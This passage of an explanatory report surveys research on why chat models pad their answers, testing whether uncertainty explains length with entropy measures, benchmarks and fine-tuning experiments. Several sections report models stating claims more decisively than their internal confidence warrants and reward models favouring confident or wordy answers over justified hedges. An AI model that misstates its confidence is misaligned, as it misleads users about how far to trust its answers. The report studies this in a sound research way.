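Writing at length can thus make a model more accurate even if its longest traces are its least accurate. Similarly, people who see a doctor often are in worse health than people who don't, although the visits may well help them.

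Some of the text in a trace may still be waste. A model might find the factors of 8,633 and then check them six more times, and a token count would not distinguish those checks from the divisions that found the answer. So the studies of trace length give little evidence about why a chat model adds travel advice after answering "Canberra".

### Why average entropy falls as an answer gets longer

A direct test of uncertainty compensation would compare an answer's length with an uncertainty score. Average token entropy is the obvious score to use, but it tends to fall as a text goes on.

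Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this fall with what they call the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. They start from $H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$, the total entropy of everything the model might write in $N$ tokens after a prompt $x$. Dividing by $N$ gives an average per token, and taking the exponential turns that average back into a number of options:

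$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right).$$

Like perplexity, $B$ can be read as a number of equally likely options, but it covers all the answers the model could have produced, not only the one it wrote. There are too many of these to list, so the researchers estimated $B$ from 50 sampled outputs.

The branching factor of Llama-3-70B, a base model, and of its fine-tuned chat version was recomputed every five tokens. In most cases it fell smoothly as the output grew, though with some local rises. Chat models generally started much lower than base models, in one case at 1.2 compared with 12, but the branching factor fell in both.

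The fall also appeared when the prompt was a string of random characters, which has no answer to settle on, so it is not necessarily a sign that the model is settling on an answer. To find the cause, researchers later replaced the text at the start of a model's output with an equally long block of random tokens, then let the same model continue from there. This experiment also appears in a doctoral dissertation, Yang (2026), *Beyond Surface Alignment*.

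The branching factor jumped after the swap, which shows that it doesn't depend only on position. It then fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and chat models, although one small Qwen model behaved differently. Yang and colleagues conclude that the fall comes mainly from the model conditioning on its own growing text, because each word it writes narrows what can plausibly follow, whatever the subject. They don't claim to know the internal mechanism.

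Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, plotted the average entropy of Qwen 2.5 along its reasoning traces for school mathematics problems. Entropy fell by a similar amount whether the final answer was right or wrong, and the two curves separated only in certain stretches. However, a few features of the curve's shape, such as its slope, predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807 in tests of five models on two benchmarks.

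An invented example shows how this fall in entropy affects the average. Suppose a model answers a question with token entropies of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5 bits at the first three positions and 2.0 bits at every later position. One version of the answer stops after three tokens, and the other continues for seven more. Assume the model is equally uncertain about the answer in both.

| Measure | Three tokens | Ten tokens |
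|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the first token | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Total entropy | 9.5 bits | 23.5 bits |
| Average entropy | 3.17 bits | 2.35 bits |
| Branching factor ($2$ to the power of the average) | 9.0 | 5.1 |

The longer answer is neither more certain nor much less certain than the shorter one, although its average uncertainty per token is lower and its total is much higher. For an answer of $n$ tokens, with $n$ at least 3, the average is $2 + 3.5/n$ bits, so it falls towards 2 bits as the answer gets longer.

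The distortion can be large enough to reverse a real effect. Suppose the model that writes ten tokens is less certain than the other, with an entropy of 6.0 bits at the first token instead of 4.0. Its average is then 2.55 bits, still well below the 3.17 bits of the shorter, more certain answer. A researcher who relied on the average would wrongly report that long answers are more certain. In the verbosity compensation study, perplexity rose with length, so this distortion, which lowers the average for longer answers, is unlikely to explain that result.

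One remedy is to compare only responses of similar length. Braun and colleagues sorted each model's responses into ten groups by token count and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC for average entropy dropped only from 0.673 to 0.658, while the AUROC for TokUR, which disturbs the model's weights slightly and adds up the effect over all the tokens, dropped by 0.094. The AUROC for length itself dropped to 0.524, but this was almost inevitable because the responses in each group have similar lengths.

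Matching answers on length works for detecting errors, but it can't test uncertainty compensation because it removes the differences in length that the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

### Measuring doubt at the first token

A researcher can avoid the average altogether and measure uncertainty at the start of the answer, before length has had any chance to matter. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, do this with a score they call first-token confidence. It uses the 100 most likely tokens at the first position that carries content, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and compares their entropy $H$ with the highest value it could have:

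$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. In the earlier example, where the reply could open with a city or with "The", the model that knew Australia's capital would score 0.82 and the unsure one 0.70.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 factual questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence predicted correct answers at least as well as a method that samples ten further answers and checks how many agree in meaning with the original, and it needed about an eleventh of the computation to generate answers. Its average AUROC was 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.839 and 0.748 for the sampling method.

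They also checked whether the score was only a stand-in for length. Confidence and length did have a weak negative correlation, so less confident answers were slightly longer, as uncertainty compensation predicts. But wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, which would produce such a correlation by itself. The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation, which shows what remains of the link between confidence ($\phi$) and length ($L$) once correctness ($c$) has been taken into account:

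$$r_{\phi L \cdot c} = \frac{r_{\phi L} - r_{\phi c}\, r_{L c}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{\phi c}^2)(1 - r_{L c}^2)}}.$$

If, for instance, correctness had a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and −0.3 with length, those two correlations alone would produce a correlation of −0.15 between confidence and length. If the raw correlation were also −0.15, the partial correlation controlling for correctness would be zero.

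| Questions | Model | Raw correlation | Controlling for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Almost no correlation remains on PopQA. On TriviaQA, a small correlation remains for two of the three models, but even the strongest, −0.18, accounts for only about 3% of the variation. If uncertainty lengthens short factual answers in these models, the effect this measure detects is slight.

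But controlling for correctness may also remove some of the effect of uncertainty, because uncertainty is one reason models get answers wrong. If a model were right whenever it was confident in its first token and wrong whenever it wasn't, there would be no differences in confidence to compare with length within either its right answers or its wrong ones. Uncertainty could be causing every extra word, and the control would hide it. The raw correlations probably overstate the effect and the partial ones may understate it, but all twelve figures are small.

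The first token has blind spots as well:

- Like other token-level scores, it picks up doubt about wording. The rule for finding the first token skips punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", but apparently not ordinary words, so the earlier model that always names Canberra but has three equally likely openings would score only 0.76.
- Different answers can share a first token. A model torn between South Africa and South Korea could be completely confident about "South".
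- It misses doubt that arises later, for example over a date at the end of a sentence.

The score also relies on the first token being part of the answer. In a reasoning model, the first token begins the reasoning trace, and Braun and colleagues found that its probability was nearly useless for predicting errors (AUROC 0.533). Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short factual answers and warn that the method may not work for long ones.

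### Resampling the answer

Semantic entropy is closer to the kind of uncertainty that uncertainty compensation refers to, because it measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The formula doesn't include answer length, though length can affect how answers are grouped.

The usual method, two-way entailment, groups two answers together only if each implies the other. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, with five replies of "Canberra" and five of "Canberra, founded in 1913". The longer reply implies the shorter one, but not the other way round, so the rule, applied strictly, puts them in two groups. This gives a semantic entropy of 1 bit even though the model is certain about the capital. Verbose answers could therefore look uncertain only because they include different extra facts.

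The solution is to group only the part of each response that answers the question. Braun and colleagues took ten samples per question and grouped the answers this way, leaving out the reasoning traces. Semantic entropy then had an AUROC of 0.678 over all responses and about 0.660 among responses of similar length, so length explained little of its performance. Among responses of similar length, it was only 0.001 better than average token entropy, which needs no extra samples.

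Althoubi found a clearer advantage for resampling. Entropy over eight sampled answers predicted errors well in every model, with average AUROCs between 0.828 and 0.879. Entropy over the tokens of a single answer predicted them inconsistently. In one model its AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks, so on at least one benchmark the model's more confident answers tended to be the wrong ones.

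Resampling fails to detect an error when the model makes the same mistake every time. Althoubi cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but did slightly worse than chance (0.46) on errors that were the same in all fifteen samples. Reasoning makes repeated errors more common. When Althoubi turned reasoning on in the smaller Qwen3 model, the chance that two wrong answers to a MATH-500 problem would match rose from 0.379 to 0.509. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across model sizes and benchmarks.

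A model that gives the same wrong answer fifteen times gets a low uncertainty score. This is a serious flaw in an error detector, but it matters less here because the model does have little answer uncertainty, so the score is correct. If such a model also writes long answers, uncertainty compensation is not the reason.

A bigger problem is that writing at length can itself reduce uncertainty. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen3 model gave 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it. A model might begin a long trace because it is uncertain, yet reach the same answer every time. Semantic entropy over the finished answers would then be low and would miss the initial uncertainty. To detect it, a researcher would also have to ask for an immediate answer, before the model writes anything else, and compare it with the finished one.

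Semantic entropy also gives one score per question, so if one of ten responses is three times as long as the others, all ten still share the same score. The measure can show that a model writes more on questions where it is less sure, but question difficulty could also explain that pattern. It can't show why one response to a question is longer than another.

### Lengthening a trace while keeping the answer fixed

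Braun and colleagues isolated the effect of length on the scores themselves. They gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, left the space for reasoning empty, and recorded the answers. Then they filled that space with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on) and placed the same answer after it. At each length, they checked that the original answer was still the model's most likely one.

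Counting to 20,000 tells a model nothing about the colour of snow, so a good uncertainty score should hardly move. Several of the scores moved a great deal, and in opposite directions:

- Scores that add up over tokens, including TokUR, rose, because every number in the count contributed a little more.
- Scores that average over tokens, including average entropy, fell towards the value for the counting itself, which is very predictable.
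- Scores read at one position, such as the probability of the first token, stayed nearly constant.

The totals and averages in the invented example behave the same way, but these scores come from a real model. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether long answers are uncertain, just because one used a total and the other an average.

Braun and colleagues' own measure uses the model's internal state at the end of the trace. It compares how closely that state lines up with directions associated with words of doubt, such as "unclear" or "contradictory", and with those associated with words of certainty. In the counting test, the measure changed modestly and then levelled off. Used alone, it had an average AUROC of about 0.669 among responses of similar length, slightly better than average entropy. It requires access to the model's internals, which the providers of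 most commercial models don't offer.

The experiment tested only one model, on very easy questions. It also used counting as padding, which is far more predictable than ordinary prose, so real padding would dilute an average more slowly. The check on the answers was loose, because "white" could remain the most likely answer while its probability fell from 0.99 to 0.6, and a change in the score would then be partly justified.

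The test also measures how adding text changes the uncertainty score, whereas under uncertainty compensation, adding uncertainty should produce more text. In a separate experiment, the researchers increased the uncertainty by pushing the model's internal state along directions associated with doubt while it processed the question or wrote its reasoning. Its output became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions. Hesitant wording is not the same as a longer answer, but this method changes a model's apparent doubt without changing the question, which none of the correlations between length and error can do.

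## Padding when the model knows the answer

If uncertainty were the main reason chat models pad their answers, the padding should mostly disappear on questions they answer reliably. Testing this requires questions with short answers that almost any model gets right. Borisov and colleagues published such a set, YapBench, in January 2026.

### Extra text on easy questions

YapBench has 304 English prompts in three categories:

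- 60 are unclear inputs, such as "help", "42" or a row of punctuation marks. The minimum sufficient answer is a short question or acknowledgement, such as "Please rephrase."
- 126 ask for a simple fact, such as the author of *1984* or the capital of Australia.
- 118 ask for one line of code, such as the command that counts the lines in a file.

A reply with $L$ characters has an excess of $\max(0, L - B)$, where $B$ is the length of the minimum sufficient answer. The researchers took the median excess in each category so that a few very long replies couldn't dominate the result. They sent each prompt by itself, with no request to be brief. The scores therefore measure how much models write by default, not whether they would follow an instruction to write less.

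The benchmark covers 76 models, counting some twice because their reasoning can be on or off. These are the median excesses for nine of them, in characters:

| Model | Unclear inputs | Simple facts | One-line coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 |
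| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The published results stop at January 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

An excess of about 50 characters on a simple fact is hardly padding. The sentence "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer than "Jupiter", so GPT-5.2's median excess of 49.5 characters may come mostly from answering in full sentences. Starting with a safe word such as "The" could also produce an excess of that size.

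Neither explanation accounts for the longer replies. Half of the 76 models had a median excess above 127 characters on simple facts. When the researchers asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 named Alexander Fleming in its second sentence. It then described the mouldy dish, the development of the drug, the first patient and the Nobel Prize, and ended with a summary. It never suggested that anyone else might have made the discovery.

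Of the three categories, coding tasks had the highest median excess for 50 of the 76 models, while unclear inputs had the highest for only 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, correctly gave `git status` as the command for checking a folder's status in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. It then explained the output, showed a sample of it and listed several variants of the command. Explaining a command may take more characters than a remark about a planet, so the categories aren't strictly comparable. Even so, uncertainty about the answer doesn't easily explain the extra text here.

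That argument also depends on the models knowing these answers. YapBench doesn't measure their confidence or accuracy. Borisov and colleagues didn't check correctness because they considered the facts and coding tasks trivial for almost any instruction-trained model. That assumption is safe for capitals and chemical symbols, but less safe for some of the coding tasks, which include text-matching patterns that a small model could easily get wrong.

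Comparing models from the same family gives a rough check, since the smaller ones usually know less. On simple facts, the larger Llama model had the higher median excess, with 125.5 characters for Llama 3.3 70B and 96.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same was true of GPT-4.1, with 83.5 for the full model and 41.5 for nano. In the GPT-5 family, the smaller model had the higher excess, with 105 for GPT-5 mini and 8.5 for GPT-5. Less knowledgeable models therefore don't consistently pad more, although models within a family may also differ in their training.

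Newer models don't pad less either. Among 57 models with known release dates, the overall excess rose slightly with date ($r = 0.21$), and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest excess. The correlation is weak, but if missing knowledge were the main cause of padding, the excess should have fallen as models improved.

Unclear inputs differ because they create doubt about what the user wants. Gemini 3 Flash replied to "42" with facts about molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and computer characters, as well as the novel that made the number famous. This resembles listing candidates, since each fact covers something the user might have meant. In its reasoning before replying to "1", DeepSeek-V3.2 considered asking for clarification but settled on offering facts about the number because its instruction was to be helpful.

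Borisov and colleagues attribute such replies to a learned tendency to offer help. The DeepSeek example suggests that doubt can also contribute, when a model is unsure what to do and chooses the longer option out of habit.

### Calculating a number the question already gives

In an older experiment, *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) removed the need to know any facts by taking school mathematics problems and replacing the final question with one about a number already in the text. In one problem, a large pizza has 16 slices, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. They called the resulting 2,978 questions GSM8K-Zero and counted a reply as redundant if it contained a mathematical operator such as ×, + or =.

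They also repeated the test with several models after adding a sentence that let the models skip the step-by-step reasoning if the question was simple enough.

| Model | Replies with calculation | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation | Replies with calculation when free to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.7% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% | 25.7% |
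| Claude 2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.6% | 80.2% | 36.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4's seemingly needless calculations may not be clear cases of padding with a known answer. Its accuracy is 100% because the researchers used it to filter the questions and dropped those it got wrong. But when they read 250 of the questions, they judged about 15% to be faulty. Only 11.7% of GPT-4's replies contained calculations, so many of those may have been replies to faulty questions.

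The other models were often wrong when they calculated, so they may have misread the question, even though it contained the answer. On the pizza question, Llama 2 70B added up all the slices the character had bought and answered 48.

The permission to skip steps is more informative. It added no facts, but every model that received it calculated less. Accuracy also rose, from 41.4% to 68.3% for Llama 2 7B, though only from 88.4% to 88.5% for Claude 2. Some of the errors must have come from the habit of calculating. Since one sentence of permission greatly reduced that habit, missing knowledge can't explain it. However, all these models are several generations old, and even with permission they calculated in at least a quarter of their replies.

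### How training can reward length without doubt

A model can learn to pad from a reward model that has picked up raters' preference for longer answers. Chiang and Lee (2024) had no access to the companies' reward models, so they tested for this preference by having ChatGPT and GPT-4 choose between long and short answers to GSM8K-Zero questions. When both answers were correct, both models chose the long one more often. When only the short one was correct, ChatGPT still chose the long one more often, but GPT-4 chose the short one 61% of the time and the long one 34%.

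Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated length more carefully. They took 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and used GPT-4o to write two versions of each answer, one wordier but otherwise as similar as possible. Reward models and chat models acting as judges chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. This preference is moderate, and the figure is imprecise because it rests on only 100 questions.

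The researchers tested four other features in the same way: lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. So the reward models had learned to favour features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

The bias may have changed direction since then. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics answers. They measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer was about 171 words long and when it was padded to about 477. An older reward model did better with the padded answers, but several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The newer models' makers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and may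 have overcorrected.

Reward models that favour length are a plausible source of padding in older chatbots, but a less certain source in current ones. Most commercial chatbots' reward models aren't public.

Preference training can amplify even a slight bias, although a penalty of strength $\beta$ usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training:

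$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the trained model's. Suppose the starting model answers the question about Australia's capital with a bare "Canberra" 80% of the time and a padded version 20% of the time. The reward model scores the padded version just 0.2 higher, which means it expects people to prefer that version 55% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of padding are multiplied by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the padded version's share rises from 20% to 65%. The model's certainty about Canberra doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

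Real training can have a similar effect, as when preference training doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token, and compared it with a model trained the same way without the penalty. With the heaviest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, even though accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

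So a reward for brevity can make a model sound more certain while it becomes less accurate. The loss of accuracy is also a reason not to treat all removable text as padding, since some of the text the model cut, or the way it learned to cut, evidently affected accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach padding without any reward model. Suppose 90 of every 100 target answers to simple factual questions add background after the fact. Fine-tuning then moves the probability of the EOS token right after the fact towards 0.1, however well the model knows the fact.

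The evidence for this route is mostly indirect. Lambert's exercise with a rambling base model shows that fine-tuning can change when a model stops. Chiang and Lee suggest that models learned to calculate whenever a prompt looked like a mathematics problem because developers trained them on worked solutions. They didn't test this by training one model with such examples and another without them. Target length may also confound Han's controlled study.

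### Caveats are weak evidence of doubt

One of Borisov and colleagues' worked examples gives the freezing point of water as 0 °C at standard pressure, then notes that impurities or changes in pressure can shift it. The reply is 146 characters longer than the baseline. The caveat isn't a sign that the model doubts the answer, because it is true and a model could be completely certain of it, even though caveats look more like signs of doubt than any other kind of padding.

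Other caveats do express doubt, as in "The capital is probably Canberra." To find out whether such wording matches a model's own uncertainty, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split each reply into separate claims. A judge model rated how decisively each claim was worded ($d_n$), from 0 to 1. The researchers then sampled 20 further replies and measured how consistently they supported the claim, which gave the model's internal confidence ($c_n$) on the same scale. For a reply with $N$ claims, the match between wording and confidence is

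$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |d_n - c_n|.$$

If "probably Canberra" had a decisiveness of 0.7 but every sampled reply agreed on Canberra, the score would be 0.7. The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounded completely certain would then score about 0.5.

Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten datasets. They often did not hedge, and their wording stayed decisive even when their sampled replies disagreed widely. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the researchers picked the best prompt for each dataset.

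Fine-tuning may weaken the link between wording and confidence. Across datasets, the correlation between the two was 0.65 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.09 for its chat version. In Tulu 3 8B, whose makers released its intermediate versions, the correlation was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning and −0.08 after preference training. But in Qwen 2.5 7B it was low for both the base version (0.14) and the chat version (0.05). These figures compare dataset averages, so they don't measure how well the wording of a single answer reflects the model's confidence in it.

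Models might still use hedges consistently, but with their own meanings. A model could say "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was 90%, which would mislead readers but still carry information. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedging phrase for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

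The averages predicted confidence fairly well within one dataset. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset but 0.26 on questions from other datasets. The phrases also had similar average confidence, so a reader couldn't learn much from the choice between "perhaps" and "I think".

Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across datasets. Much of this consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan removed "no hedge" from the ranking, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Whether a model hedges at all may therefore be more informative than which phrase it uses. But Liu and Cohan prompted the models to hedge when uncertain, so the result may not apply to caveats that models add by default.

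Reward models may explain why chat models so rarely express doubt. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with this hedge, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training with such rewards would discourage a model from admitting doubt, even when doubt was justified, but could still encourage padding that sounds confident.

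Developers can also train hedging separately from knowledge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models to match their hedges to how much their answers vary, while trying to leave those answers unchanged. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), the method improved the calibration of hedges. The same review describes an earlier study in which models gave an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations.

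A model can thus learn caveats as a matter of style, so the presence or absence of a caveat is not by itself evidence of how certain the model is. None of these studies tests whether doubt makes models add confident-sounding background instead of caveats.

### A habit that may have begun with doubt

Uncertainty could also contribute to padding indirectly. Suppose a user asks why a car won't start. A rater who can't inspect the car has good reason to prefer a reply that mentions the battery, the fuel and the starter motor over one that mentions only the battery. If training contains many comparisons like this, a model might learn to write long answers in general, including when asked for Australia's capital.

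Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that reward models may use length as a stand-in for comprehensiveness. They also suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less because these are harder to prove wrong.

As an invented example of what this account requires, suppose that extra text raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison by 20 percentage points when the question is doubtful and lowers it by 5 points when the answer is clear. If 30% of questions are doubtful, a model that always pads gains an average of $0.3 \times 20 - 0.7 \times 5 = 2.5$ points over one that never pads. A model that pads only on doubtful questions gains an average of 6 points.

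Training should therefore favour padding only when the model is uncertain, if the model can learn to do this. Padding could still spread to easy questions if the reward model gives the same bonus for length on every question, or if the chat model is poor at adjusting its writing to its own certainty. The weak link between hedging and confidence makes the second explanation plausible, although a model could be bad at hedging and still adjust its length.

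The uncertainty in this account may also be the rater's rather than the model's. Even when a model can reliably give the correct answer, it might learn to add detail because raters who couldn't check the answer found the detail reassuring.

Raters can also prefer longer replies for reasons unrelated to doubt. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreeing tactfully takes more words. A rater who valued honest disagreement would then tend to choose longer replies.

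The published preferences for length are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether raters rewarded extra text more when the answer was in doubt. Even if raters did, uncertainty would explain only how models learned to pad, but Zhang and colleagues use it to explain the length of individual answers. A model that pads out of habit would add the same travel advice after "Canberra" however certain it was.

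## A controlled test with models trained not to under-answer

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing the answers of finished models. In a May 2026 preprint, Han instead varied the training. Han fine-tuned one model in three ways, one of which discourages answers that say too little, and then asked all three versions to keep their answers narrow. If one version still writes more than the others, its training is the likely cause, because all three started with the same knowledge.

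### One model, three kinds of target answer

The starting model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each variant learned from its own set of target answers:

- Baseline targets answer the question directly and in proportion.
- Anti-underanswering targets add context or related help when a short answer would be too little.
- Minimal-boundary targets give only the minimum sufficient answer.

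The training data are 240 triplets in Chinese. Each has one user request and a target answer of each kind, so the variants learned from identical requests. Han built them from only 12 source cases, combining each with five ways of framing the request and four versions of its body. This design keeps the comparison controlled, but 12 cases are a narrow sample of what people ask a chatbot.

The main outcome is suppressibility, meaning how far a learned habit disappears when the user asks for a narrower answer. Default length can be a misleading measure of this. Suppose one model writes 100 characters by default and 20 when told to be brief, while another writes 60 and 55. The first is wordier by default, but the second's habit is harder to suppress because its answers barely shorten when the user asks for brevity.

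Han tested the variants on 50 items kept out of training, with three different requests. These are the average lengths in Chinese characters:

| Request | Baseline | Anti-underanswering | Minimal-boundary | Anti-underanswering minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough, but don't ramble | 23.44 | 33.78 | 28.74 | +10.34 (1.78 to 19.84) |
| Cover only the current request | 22.16 | 40.38 | 27.28 | +18.22 (7.96 to 31.68) |
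| Add no help I didn't ask for | 24.10 | 28.64 | 26.96 | +4.54 (−0.48 to 9.78) |

The anti-underanswering variant wrote the most under every request, but the interval for the third request includes zero, so that gap could be due to chance. The gap under the second request is the most convincing. The first request invites a reasonably full answer, so the model may have written some of the extra text to comply with it. Han interprets the extra text as overshoot because the request also rules out rambling.

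Surprisingly, the minimal-boundary variant wrote more than the baseline under all three requests, even though it learned from the narrowest targets. The gaps shrink to 5.04, 13.10 and 1.68 characters when measured against this variant instead of the baseline. The intervals come from resampling the 50 items, so they don't include variation from retraining the same variants.

### Did the small model follow the request at all?

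The main comparison gives answer lengths only under the three requests, so it can't show whether the requests brought the variants closer together. A supplementary test helps with this because it paired each request to say less with a request to say more.

The anti-underanswering variant averaged 87.17 characters when asked for a minimal answer and 74.50 when asked for a fuller one. The baseline also wrote slightly more when asked for a minimal answer, with 26.00 characters against 23.00. Requests about extra help worked better on the anti-underanswering variant, which wrote 49.83 characters when told not to add help and 68.67 when told to add it.

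A model this small may not understand some of the requests. The baseline would then seem to comply better than the anti-underanswering variant only because its answers were already shorter. Training would still have affected answer length, but the result would not be evidence of a habit that persists despite instructions.

The wording of a request also affects reply length. In an exploratory check on the standard version of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small English-language model, replies averaged 353.8 characters when the model was asked for no extra help and 122.2 when it was asked for only the answer. A user who gets a long reply after asking for no extra help may just need to ask for only the answer.

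### The uncertainty probe

To test uncertainty compensation, Han recorded the token probabilities for 24 answers from the variant trained not to under-answer and split the answers at the median length. Han also split the same 24 answers by prompt, comparing those given under a neutral prompt with those given when the prompt asked for the minimum sufficient answer.

| Answers | Average length (characters) | Token entropy | Top-two margin |
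|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter half | 27.75 | 3.398 | 0.211 |
| Longer half | 103.75 | 2.550 | 0.301 |
| Neutral prompt | 56.33 | 2.926 | 0.252 |
| Minimum sufficient answer requested | 75.17 | 3.021 | 0.260 |

The longer half had lower entropy and a larger margin, so by these scores the variant was more certain while writing its long answers. If it had written more because it was unsure, both differences should have been reversed. Han concludes that the results do not support simple uncertainty compensation.

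That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Each half has only 12 of the 24 answers, and the preprint gives no interval for the difference. All 24 answers also come from one variant, so the probe can't show whether training against under-answering lengthened the model's answers by making it less certain in general. Testing that would require comparing this variant with the baseline.

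The two halves probably also contain answers to different questions. A request for a list of routine steps could produce a long, predictable answer, while a request for a title could produce a short one with many possible wordings. Entropy would then be lower for the long answer even if the model had no doubts about either.

A larger problem is that average entropy usually falls as a text goes on, which could account for all of Han's difference. Suppose the first 27.75 characters of the long answers had an average entropy of 3.398, the same as the short answers. If tokens were spread evenly over the characters, the other 76 characters would have to average 2.24 for the whole answer to average 2.550. A fall of about a third after the opening would produce the entire difference. The long answers could even have begun with more uncertainty than the short ones. If their opening averaged 4.0,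 the rest would have to average 2.02.

Stock phrases could cause such a fall. In an experiment described in Yang's dissertation, a short opening in the style of a chat assistant made a base model's continuation much more predictable. An offer of further help is similarly predictable, however uncertain the model was about the answer before it.

The second split gave a different result from the first. The averages imply 12 answers under each prompt, probably to the same 12 questions, which would make this the better-matched comparison. The longer answers had slightly higher entropy, as uncertainty compensation predicts, but also a slightly larger margin, which it doesn't predict. The entropy difference was 0.095, about a ninth of the difference between the long and short halves. With so few answers, this could easily be noise, so the split supports neither side.

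Oddly, the answers were also longer when the prompt asked for the minimum. The variant averaged only 40.38 characters with that request in the main test, so these 12 answers may not be typical of its writing.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Much larger studies have since compared length and entropy across answers to the same question. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts in four tasks. For each prompt, they calculated the correlation between an answer's length and its average token entropy, then averaged the correlations. They did this for the base and chat versions of three models.

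| Task | Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Base | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| Mathematics | Chat | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Coding | Base | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| Coding | Chat | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Sentence completion | Base | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Sentence completion | Chat | 0.52 | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| Story writing | Base | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
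| Story writing | Chat | 0.16 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

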